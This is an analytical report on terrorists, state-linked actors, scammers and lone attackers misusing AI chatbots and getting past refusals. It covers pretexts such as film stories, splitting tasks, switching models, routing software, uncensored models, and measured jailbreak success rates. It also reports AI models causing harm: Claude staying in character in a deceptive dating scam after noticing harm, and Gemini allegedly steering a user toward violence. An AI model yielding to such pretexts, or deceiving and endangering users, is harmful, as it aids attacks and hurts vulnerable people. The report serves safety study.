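Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign operatives had held repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes trainers using a projector to show the group's top people how the chatbots worked, and explaining how to prompt and jailbreak them. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, adds that the trainers used laptops with encryption software and a VPN, which hides a user's location.

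ISIS also paid for subscriptions and gave some of the training online, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. According to the study, similar training has probably reached other ISIS affiliates, because ISIS runs its provinces as a network and spreads technical skills among them. This is a reasonable guess, but the interviews cover only Nigeria.

Both factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 people. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* quotes a report that the teams included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. The teams managed accounts on several platforms, put questions to the models and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions to superiors.

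Under this arrangement, a faction of thousands can use jailbreaks if a dozen people know how, and it keeps the ability when one of them dies or defects. Members can also get help from the foreign trainers when a model refuses, so their own skill may matter less than that of the people they can ask.

### How members got round refusals

The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said the models sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives, military information and attack planning, but that trained users could get around the refusals. One former commander told Juelich that "boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions."

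The methods they described were simple. According to ASIS, one commander said users could say they needed the details for a film or something similar. This pretext takes no more technical knowledge than the stories hackers tell about contests and university projects. When a model refused a request, users also tried another model, and they changed accounts when a company blocked one or it became risky to use.

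Users can weaken even good safeguards by switching models. Suppose six models each refuse a harmful request 90% of the time. If their refusals were independent, someone who tried all six would have a 47% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance is lower because companies train their models to refuse much the same things. But a user needs only one company with weak safeguards. Juelich made this point to the Washington Examiner in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), arguing that society is only as safe as the weakest provider allows.

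Members didn't need a jailbreak to ask for general information or help with logistics and vehicle repair, which no safeguard is meant to block. They also asked about explosives design and attack planning, which safeguards are meant to block. Interviews can show that members made both kinds of request, but memory is a poor guide to how common each kind was, or to how often a particular story worked on a particular model.

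### What AI changed for the group

Former members described using AI before, during and after attacks. They said it had helped them make more powerful bombs, identify and maintain captured weapons, and work out what had gone wrong in an operation. One recalled sending 200 fighters on an attack and losing 60. With advice from AI, the group learned that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

ISWAP used AI to work out how to copy a film stunt so that its fighters could jump motorcycles over the trenches around fortified bases. *The Handler Was the App*, by dexteringram, recounts how mechanics tuned the bikes and riders practised over trenches they had dug themselves, before the group took a base. The Decoder reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A question about jumping a motorcycle is unlikely to trigger a refusal, so a jailbreak probably played no part in this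 success. Another former fighter said AI had helped the group avoid trial and error, but the jump still took a great deal of it.

The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and HSToday reports that it doesn't claim AI enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. A passage quoted by ASIS makes a stronger claim, that several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single one would have allowed, such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites. Both statements can be true if AI was one contributor among several, but in that case the drone attacks don't show how much AI added.

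Other help arrived at the same time. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI spread along the routes that had long carried weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics between jihadist groups. If a foreign trainer introduced fighters to AI and also knew how to build bombs, the fighters might wrongly credit AI for improvements that came from the trainer's own skill. Comparing units that received AI training with units that received only conventional training would help separate the two effects, but probably nobody outside the group has those records.

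### How far to trust the testimony

The former members were describing events from a year or more earlier. Some may have exaggerated what they knew, and others may have played down their own part by giving more credit to AI or to their leaders. Because the factions restricted access, a commander who only received advice from an AI team might know little about what its members typed. Technical specialists are better witnesses to the prompts if they used the models themselves.

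If the interviewees' involvement ended in 2024, their accounts of training in 2025 must be second-hand, unless some of them stayed in touch with the group. This makes claims about the later sessions less certain, but it doesn't undermine the central finding, because ASIS dates most of the AI use in the study to 2024.

Despite these problems, the testimony is strong evidence that the group organised its use of AI and that some members used jailbreaks. The accounts are specific, come from both factions and include an embarrassing failure rate on motorcycles. They are weaker evidence of how well the jailbreaks worked. Users who get an answer after telling a chatbot a false story may credit the story even if the model would have answered without it, and they may not notice if the answer is wrong or watered down.

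AI companies could check some of this against their own records. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that interviews like these are imperfect on their own but could be very valuable when combined with company data and intelligence. She proposes a centre where officials and company representatives could share this information securely.

### How the companies replied

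OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its policies prohibit terrorist activity and that its systems are designed to refuse requests related to building weapons. It said it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic said its safeguards are built to refuse requests tied to violence, attack planning and building explosives, and that no company can counter these threats alone. Neither company said in these replies whether it had found Boko Haram's accounts.

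Companies also told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved greatly since 2024, according to ASIS. This is plausible, and the study did not test whether the group's methods would still work. But in spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, reports that all four produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours. Each model's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

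The investigation provides evidence about the safeguards but doesn't show what terrorists do. The investigators had time, and they checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which many attackers couldn't do. Still, the investigation weakens the argument that the film story worked only because the models of 2024 were easy to fool, since simple methods were still enough for a patient user two years later.

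### Do other extremists use jailbreaks?

Extremists have used image and video generators for propaganda since soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to Fortune (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that ISIS-K, the Islamic State's affiliate in Afghanistan and nearby countries, now endorses AI after earlier scepticism. It also summarises work by Broekaert and Webber, who found that terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. The plotters used AI for research, planning and step-by-step guidance.

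More plotters will use chatbots as more people in general do, but that doesn't imply more jailbreaks, because some of their questions will sound innocent enough not to need one. Jailbreaks circulate on Telegram, where Bitsight's researchers looked for them, and extremists use Telegram heavily. An extremist could easily copy one, but to show that this happens, a researcher would need to find jailbreaks in extremist channels and evidence that a member used one. The Nigerian interviews suggest that an organised group may not need public channels, since its trainers can teach methods in person.

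*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in a West Point counterterrorism journal, accepts that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient but finds limited evidence that it significantly enhances operational capability. The Nigerian study, which appeared two months later, provides the sort of evidence the article found lacking. It challenges the article's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because it reports former members' belief that AI helped and doesn't measure how much.

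*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that a lack of knowledge has rarely been the only thing preventing terrorists from building a weapon. They also need materials, organisation and the desire to use it. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and money have a reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. This is relevant to the former Boko Haram members who expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons. Juelich, quoted in The Decoder, found that Boko Haram had considered such weapons before, but that its use of AI remains conventional. Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone jailbroke a model to get help with a chemical or biological weapon.

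### Weapons developers who used Claude

Anthropic's records show a different kind of user. In September 2026, Anthropic described six operations involving conventional weapons, which the table summarises.

| Users | What they got from Claude | How they got round controls |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Software for guiding rockets and missiles | Hid the purpose and split up the work |
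| Someone linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | A proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo weapon, and parts of its software | Posed as a US defence manufacturer and split up the work |
| A small freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Split up the work and hid their location |
| A Chinese military researcher | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Split up the work |
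| A procurement manager in Moscow | Supplier research and purchasing documents | Hid their location |
| A Chinese defence intelligence writer | Briefings on energy weapons from public sources | None described |

The first four already had expertise and access to weapons hardware, and mainly used Claude to write software or documents faster. The Yemeni cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, then returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. However, by the time of the ban, the cell had built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

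Posing as a US manufacturer is a straightforward pretext. Splitting the work across sessions is more like what the Chinese spies did when they divided an attack among several Claude agents. Anthropic judges that these users split the work to conceal their programmes, but many engineers also work this way on large projects, and any single conversation shows little sign of intent.

Anthropic doesn't offer its service in China or Russia, so even a user there with an innocent request would have to evade the account checks. The Moscow procurement manager's evasion consisted mostly of getting around these checks. Each request for a supplier list or a price quotation looked ordinary. The manager also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described how to evade European trade controls, and Claude helped with these without being given a false story about their purpose.

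### Scientists working with dangerous organisms

Anthropic also described five cases in which the users were working scientists whose research could support the development of biological weapons. The company does not assert that they meant harm. The same experiment can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and scientists may not know how their work will be used. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

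The first case comes closest to an organised attempt to defeat refusals. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Its developer had added a way to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them.

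Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests straight to more permissive models, and used Claude to write much of the code. The developer told Claude that the change was meant to reduce needless refusals, which would be a reasonable aim for an honest company. So the clearest deception in the case was about software for avoiding the safeguards. The scientists didn't have to learn a jailbreak, because the platform handled refusals for them. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

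In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones. This limited what the researcher could get, which Anthropic estimates was mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

The other three users met little resistance. One customer of a reseller had the more capable Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The classifier let the proposal through because it focused on weakening a virus. Two researchers studied or redesigned toxins for projects they described as largely therapeutic. One of them told Claude to keep the toxin and the viral proteins vague in progress reports, presumably to hide them from the reports' readers rather than from Claude, which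 was helping to write about them.

Anthropic says its classifier allowed the toxin work by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could have catastrophic effects. A jailbreak would have been unnecessary in these cases. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

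Anthropic thinks users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because sophisticated users can keep their requests plausible. The biology cases fit this view but can't confirm it, because the scientists' intentions are unknown. In those cases, some highly trained people put considerable effort into evading location checks and choosing a model that would answer, but they didn't use an elaborate jailbreak on the model that refused.

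### Attackers acting alone

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US soldier, died in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion, and released some of his questions, which were about explosives, ammunition and the law on buying fireworks. OpenAI said the model had given him publicly available information and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. The released questions do not show a jailbreak, because they were direct and contained no false story.

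In May 2025 a bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the blast. An FBI affidavit in the case against a man accused of supplying him with chemicals says the bomber had used an AI chat application to research explosives. The affidavit doesn't describe the application refusing to answer or the bomber getting around a refusal.

After the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content and had later found a second account. The attacker had therefore returned after a ban, but OpenAI did not say in its disclosure that the attacker had jailbroken the model.

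In a lawsuit against Google, the family of a Florida man who later killed himself alleges that Gemini drew him into a delusion and, in September 2025, sent him armed to a site near Miami airport. He did not attack anyone. If the allegations are true, Gemini proposed the violence without a jailbreak or an ordinary question from the user, and safeguards that look for deceptive users would have missed the danger.

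Four cases are too few to show how often lone attackers use jailbreaks. The published records are also selective, because police release the questions that best demonstrate planning and may consider a refusal followed by a reworded request irrelevant. A complete log would show whether the model refused, what the attacker tried next and whether the answer was useful.

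## How often do malicious users need a jailbreak at all?

Many malicious users don't need a jailbreak, although no AI company has published a figure for how many. Scams, propaganda and surveillance involve a lot of translation, drafting and routine programming, which models do for anyone. When a model does refuse, users can reword the request, try a model with weaker safeguards or manage without AI. A jailbreak matters most to people who need the abilities of a model with strong safeguards and can't get them elsewhere.

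### Requests that look ordinary

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. It says a "meaningful share" of malicious activity falls in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or harmful depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or making a website. Scammers mostly made simple requests, such as translation. One group, probably in Cambodia, invited people to a chat where half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. The scammers had made up the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

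OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, so a filter that blocked every message about a suspicious investment might mostly block potential victims.

Some of the scammers' requests were less innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam in which workers had ChatGPT write daily reports giving each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take at the end. Some told the model what they did, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Another group made membership cards for lawyers who didn't exist. OpenAI doesn't mention a jailbreak in either case. If the users didn't need one, it was because the safeguards missed something they could have caught.

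In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material, but it rated the Russian campaign 5 on a six-point scale of impact, higher than any other it had disrupted. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and that local employees who apparently knew nothing of the Russian connection wrote much of what it published. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but a request to draft an official-looking letter may not seem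 suspicious.

CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that the Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under invented names. A freelance journalist might ask for the same help with editing and pitching.

Anthropic found similar overlap between propaganda and ordinary commercial work. Someone in Kenya used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look spontaneous. That person also used the same template to promote retail brands.

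In a dating fraud that Anthropic uncovered, individual conversations gave little sign of the harm. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions read like a normal role-play request, and the conversations didn't show how the apps deceived users and made money from them. However, the instructions told Claude never to admit to being automated, which could have been a warning sign. In a few cases, such as when a user mentioned a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

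### What users do after a refusal

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes 20 influence, surveillance and fraud cases, and mentions Claude refusing requests in six of them. Six in 20 is not a reliable refusal rate, because Anthropic chose the cases for their novelty and may have left some refusals out. In the other 14, the users may have asked only for things that looked harmless, or the safeguards may have missed requests they should have stopped. The table shows how six users, four from Anthropic's report and two from OpenAI's, responded to refusals.

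| User | What the model refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware developer, on ChatGPT | Direct requests for malicious code | Asked for separate components |
| Iranian malware developer, on Claude | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into smaller tasks |
| User linked to Chinese police, on Claude | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Asked again and got guidance naming ten citizens to target |
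| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic, on Claude | Naming real people as militants | Switched to claims from anonymous sources |
| Operator of a fake-account network in Malaysia, on Claude | Several requests, including work on a defamatory dossier | Negotiated milder wording |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement, on ChatGPT | Planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |

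Most of these users responded by rewording or splitting up their requests. When this got them something the safeguards should have prevented, it was a very simple jailbreak. The propagandist in the Central African Republic seems to have settled for less than they first asked for, so the refusal may have protected the people who would have been named.

The campaign against the Japanese prime minister suggests that a refusal can matter little to a large organisation. OpenAI learned of the campaign because the same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers, so it had little need for ChatGPT's plan.

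The line between a harmless component and a malicious one is also debatable. OpenAI says its models consistently refused outright malicious requests and that the components they gave the Russian-speaking developer were not harmful in themselves. But those components included code for extracting passwords from browsers, which another company's model might have refused to write. A larger share of malicious users will need a jailbreak at companies with stricter rules.

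Surveillance software falls in the same disputed area. Claude refused when two Iranian security units asked it outright to profile people or write propaganda, but it helped with many of their surveillance tools. In Mali, a consultant probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had a warrant requirement removed from the part that writes reports on individuals. Anthropic doesn't describe Claude refusing any of the work in Mali.

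### The supply of uncensored models

People who want an uncensored model have thousands to choose from. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The number of new ones grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Counting every copy as a new model would more than triple the total. The copies still matter because they remain available when a website removes the original.

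Removing a model's refusals has become much easier. Until late 2025 it took some knowledge of how models work internally, but then a free tool made it possible with one command. The number of new original models with their refusals removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024.

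Download figures are a poor guide to how many people use these models. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each. But one person can download many models, and automated systems can download the same one repeatedly. A few popular models can also raise the average greatly. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models account for almost half of all downloads.

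10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that were built with uncensored models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Building a malicious application is better evidence of intent than downloading a model, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the application to commit a crime.

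Some users may not need an uncensored model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested models with unsafe requests, including ones for criminal instructions and election disinformation. Unmodified open-weight models answered 19.2% of them on average, and modified ones answered far more.

### Who uses unguarded models?

The best evidence of harmful use concerns sexual images. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) investigated Hugging Face's "Spaces", free demonstrations that let people run a model in a web browser. The researchers examined the most widely used Spaces and created some of their own. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all monitored requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The report also found that 95% targeted women and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any evidence of safeguards.

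These figures record what people asked for, so they are much stronger evidence of harmful intent than a count of models. They do not show how common such requests are among all users of image generators. Someone who wants a fake nude image of a classmate has to find a service that allows it, whereas any mainstream service can make a picture for a birthday card. Sexual requests would therefore be concentrated on unguarded services even if they were a small share of all requests.

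Evidence about other crimes is thinner. Lin and colleagues found what looked like an uncensored model behind one of the criminal chatbots they bought. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members used open-weight models but complained that they were slower and less capable. One reason may be the models' size, since 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored models it counted were small enough to run easily on a laptop or home graphics card.

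Some government-linked users also run models themselves. The Malian surveillance system uses local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write targeting software connected the software to a model on an internal network. These models were not necessarily uncensored. An intelligence service might well run its own model even if Claude never refused anything, because doing so keeps its data away from a foreign company and avoids relying on an account that the company can close.

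### Why was there so little misuse of Fable and Mythos?

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Neither Fable nor Mythos was involved in any of the reported misuse, including the hacking cases, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects answers from a rival's model to train its own.

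One explanation is that the safeguards worked, and in two cases they clearly affected which model people used. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards on those models were weaker. Anthropic's classifiers had also confined the bird flu researcher to two weak models.

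Safeguards are a less clear explanation for the absence of fraud and propaganda, because scammers and propagandists might never have tried Fable. A scammer who wants messages translated gains little from the most capable model available, and may already have software built around an older one.

Availability must also have made a difference. Mythos isn't open to the general public, so most malicious users couldn't have tried it without stolen access. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was suspended for part of the summer, so people could use it for less than a third of the period. If it was available for a third of the period and attracted a tenth of malicious use during that time, each case would have had about a one-in-thirty chance of involving it. In a report of 40 unrelated cases, there would then be about a one-in-four chance that none involved Fable, even if its safeguards had no effect.

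Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The platform that served virologists in unsupported countries hid its users' conversations by routing them through a service that keeps no record of them, and was discovered only through a blocked request. Fable's stricter classifiers should make failed attempts easier to notice, but a user with a convincing pretext might never trigger them.

Safeguards are the best explanation for the cases in biology and distillation, where users wanted advanced abilities and were blocked. For fraud and propaganda, the more likely explanation is that older models were good enough. Anthropic could test this by checking how many of the malicious users it has identified ever sent a request to Fable. If many tried and failed, the safeguards prevented misuse. If hardly any tried, the lack of misuse is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

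Malicious users sometimes move between models for reasons other than refusals. A fake-news network in Bangladesh used Claude to write image prompts, probably for another company's model, because Claude couldn't generate images. Anthropic found the person writing political tweets in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. That person might have turned to Claude because of the ban, or might have used both all along.

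### What is a jailbreak worth?

A jailbreak is more valuable the better the guarded model is at the task than the best unguarded alternative. For translation, the difference is close to zero because almost any model will do it. The difference is larger for finding new security flaws or planning advanced biology experiments. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got much less help from the two weak models than a more capable one would have given, so jailbreaking a stronger model could have been valuable.

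Suppose a hacker has a 30% chance of breaking into a company with a jailbroken frontier model (one of the most capable available) and a 25% chance with an uncensored model. The jailbreak adds five percentage points. If the chance rises to 60% with the next jailbroken frontier model but only to 35% with better uncensored models, a jailbreak adds 25 points, which makes it five times as valuable even if it is no more sophisticated.

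Other companies' safeguards also affect the gap. Zhipu didn't need to defeat Fable's safeguards because it could use another leading model that it considered less well protected. If every company guarded its best models as strictly, users like Zhipu would have fewer alternatives, and a jailbreak for any of those models would be more valuable.

Distillation could narrow the gap again. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and says the company used Claude's answers to train recent versions of its Qwen models. In Anthropic's research, distilled models gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects, but they did not gain Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in opposing distillation, but people already make uncensored versions of Qwen. 10a Labs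 found that Qwen accounts for 80% of the uncensored models with Chinese origins. If Alibaba releases the weights of the newly trained versions, people could remove the refusals and get some of Claude's abilities without jailbreaking Claude.

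## How skilled are the people who jailbreak models?

Most of the malicious users in public records got past refusals through persistence and simple lies. A few built software to do this for them. No published case clearly shows a criminal inventing a new kind of jailbreak. But the most skilled users are the hardest to catch, and someone skilled in one respect may be a beginner in another.

### Three kinds of skill

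A person who misuses a model may know a lot about a field that can be used to cause harm, such as hacking or virology. They may be good at getting models to answer requests that models normally refuse. Or they may be able to build software that sends requests to a model, checks the answers and tries again.

Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity separates knowledge of the field from skill with models. One score measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and whether it would help an expert or only a novice. Another, which can differ widely from the first, measures how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.

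The bird flu researcher Anthropic blocked knew the field well but used weaker models instead of a jailbreak. The virologists who had covert access to Claude through a platform contributed their knowledge of biology and relied on the platform's developer for the software.

People who are skilled at jailbreaking may achieve little without knowledge of the field they are asking about. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek on a researcher who shared what appeared to be dangerous answers from Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of them didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but an amateur could easily mistake a confident answer for a useful one. If a jailbroken model gives ten plans and only one would work, the user still needs an expert to choose. In hacking, the user can sometimes find the one that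 works by testing each program automatically, but in biology someone has to do the experiment.

Guru and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.28 between hackers' sophistication and the rest of their risk score. They measured sophistication with a single grade for technical skill, so the correlation can't show which kind of skill mattered.

### An experiment with novices in 2024

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story. Half had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten. The researchers called this half novices and the other half experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and everyone could make as many attempts as they liked.

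Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. All of these requests failed. Many novices then made small changes, which also failed. But some later invented pretexts that were more varied than those of the experts, who often borrowed from well-known jailbreaks. Everyone who claimed to need the story to protect people got a detailed answer at least once.

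Experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often, while some novices failed every time. Many people succeeded without expertise, though the results are less striking than the abstract's statement that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs" (large language models). Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, but a study of this size could miss a moderate effect.

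The study shows how little skill jailbreaking once took, since the task required no specialist knowledge and GPT-3.5 was far easier to fool than today's best-guarded models. Yu and colleagues also built a system that automatically rewrote failed prompts, and it got 729 out of 766 to work, so even then someone who could build software had a large advantage over someone typing prompts by hand.

### How much effort do strong safeguards demand?

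The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but some took much longer than others. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known flaw to get answers about biological misuse from the earlier system. Getting them from the later system took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one.

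The table lists these tests alongside more recent ones reported by The Decoder, SC Media (a cybersecurity news site) and Penligent, a security vendor that summarises OpenAI's account of testing GPT-5.6.

| Target | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading system, biology | UK AI Security Institute | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Later leading system, biology | UK AI Security Institute | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
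| GPT-5.5, hacking | UK AI Security Institute | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6, hacking | UK AI Security Institute | Hours, for some jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch |
| Fable 5, public bounty | Outside testers | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, but two that worked on a single task |
| Fable 5, private bounty | Outside testers | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
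| Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | 10a Labs | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |

These figures don't give a simple ranking of the models. The institute's testers had extensive "grey-box" access to GPT-5.6, meaning they had more information about its defences, or more access to them, than the public has. The public bounty for Fable 5 averaged about 36 seconds per attempt, so many of the attempts were probably automated or slight variations on one another. Seven hours of an expert's work may test a safeguard more severely than hundreds of hours of such attempts.

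Experts also tested Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, from June 2026, says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff tested its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually. It aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to catch people who use them.

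Almost no one could carry out the most demanding jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute ran the attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, whereas a criminal would need a steady supply of new accounts.

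Companies now run their own automated searches for jailbreaks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a powerful AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. As companies find more weaknesses this way, fewer are left for amateurs to find.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to jailbreak the two models. Fixed disguises for a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. This suggests that, against these models, software that can learn from a refusal helps an attacker much more than a prompt that someone can paste. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies says more generally that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

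### Simple techniques still work on some models

Not every company has kept up. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of leading models from four companies, run in June and July 2026 for FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests models for developers. The researchers combined simple techniques, mostly adapted from public papers, code and forums, into 1,500 jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

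The researchers tested the jailbreaks on harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
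| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had exposed. An expert saves time on these models, but a patient person without much insight could exploit them too.

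Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which a beginner would have to build. But a beginner who wants only one answer has an easier task, because the jailbreak doesn't have to work on dozens of requests. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the results measure how often safeguards failed but not how much harm the answers could do.

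The zeros don't mean that Fable 5 and Sol are secure. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even if one combination in a million worked, there would be about 100 to find. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the UK AI Security Institute had already found one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone has since found a universal jailbreak for Sol that works on hacking requests.

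### Are the most skilled attackers out of sight?

Known attackers might make attackers as a whole seem less skilled than they are, because careful ones are harder to catch. Public bounties may also miss skilled people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one potential participant in an OpenAI biology bounty who was reluctant to sign its confidentiality agreement, and they warn that people who find jailbreaks but lack a good official channel may publish or sell them. People can also earn money from this skill legally. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking leading models. Prizes bring some talented people into the open, but they won't attract someone who has a better offer or wants to use the jailbreak.

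Attackers may also be saving their best jailbreaks. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model of an attacker who can use a jailbreak now or wait for a more capable AI model. If the attacker waits, someone else may discover the jailbreak and the company may fix it, but a jailbreak that survives will be worth more.

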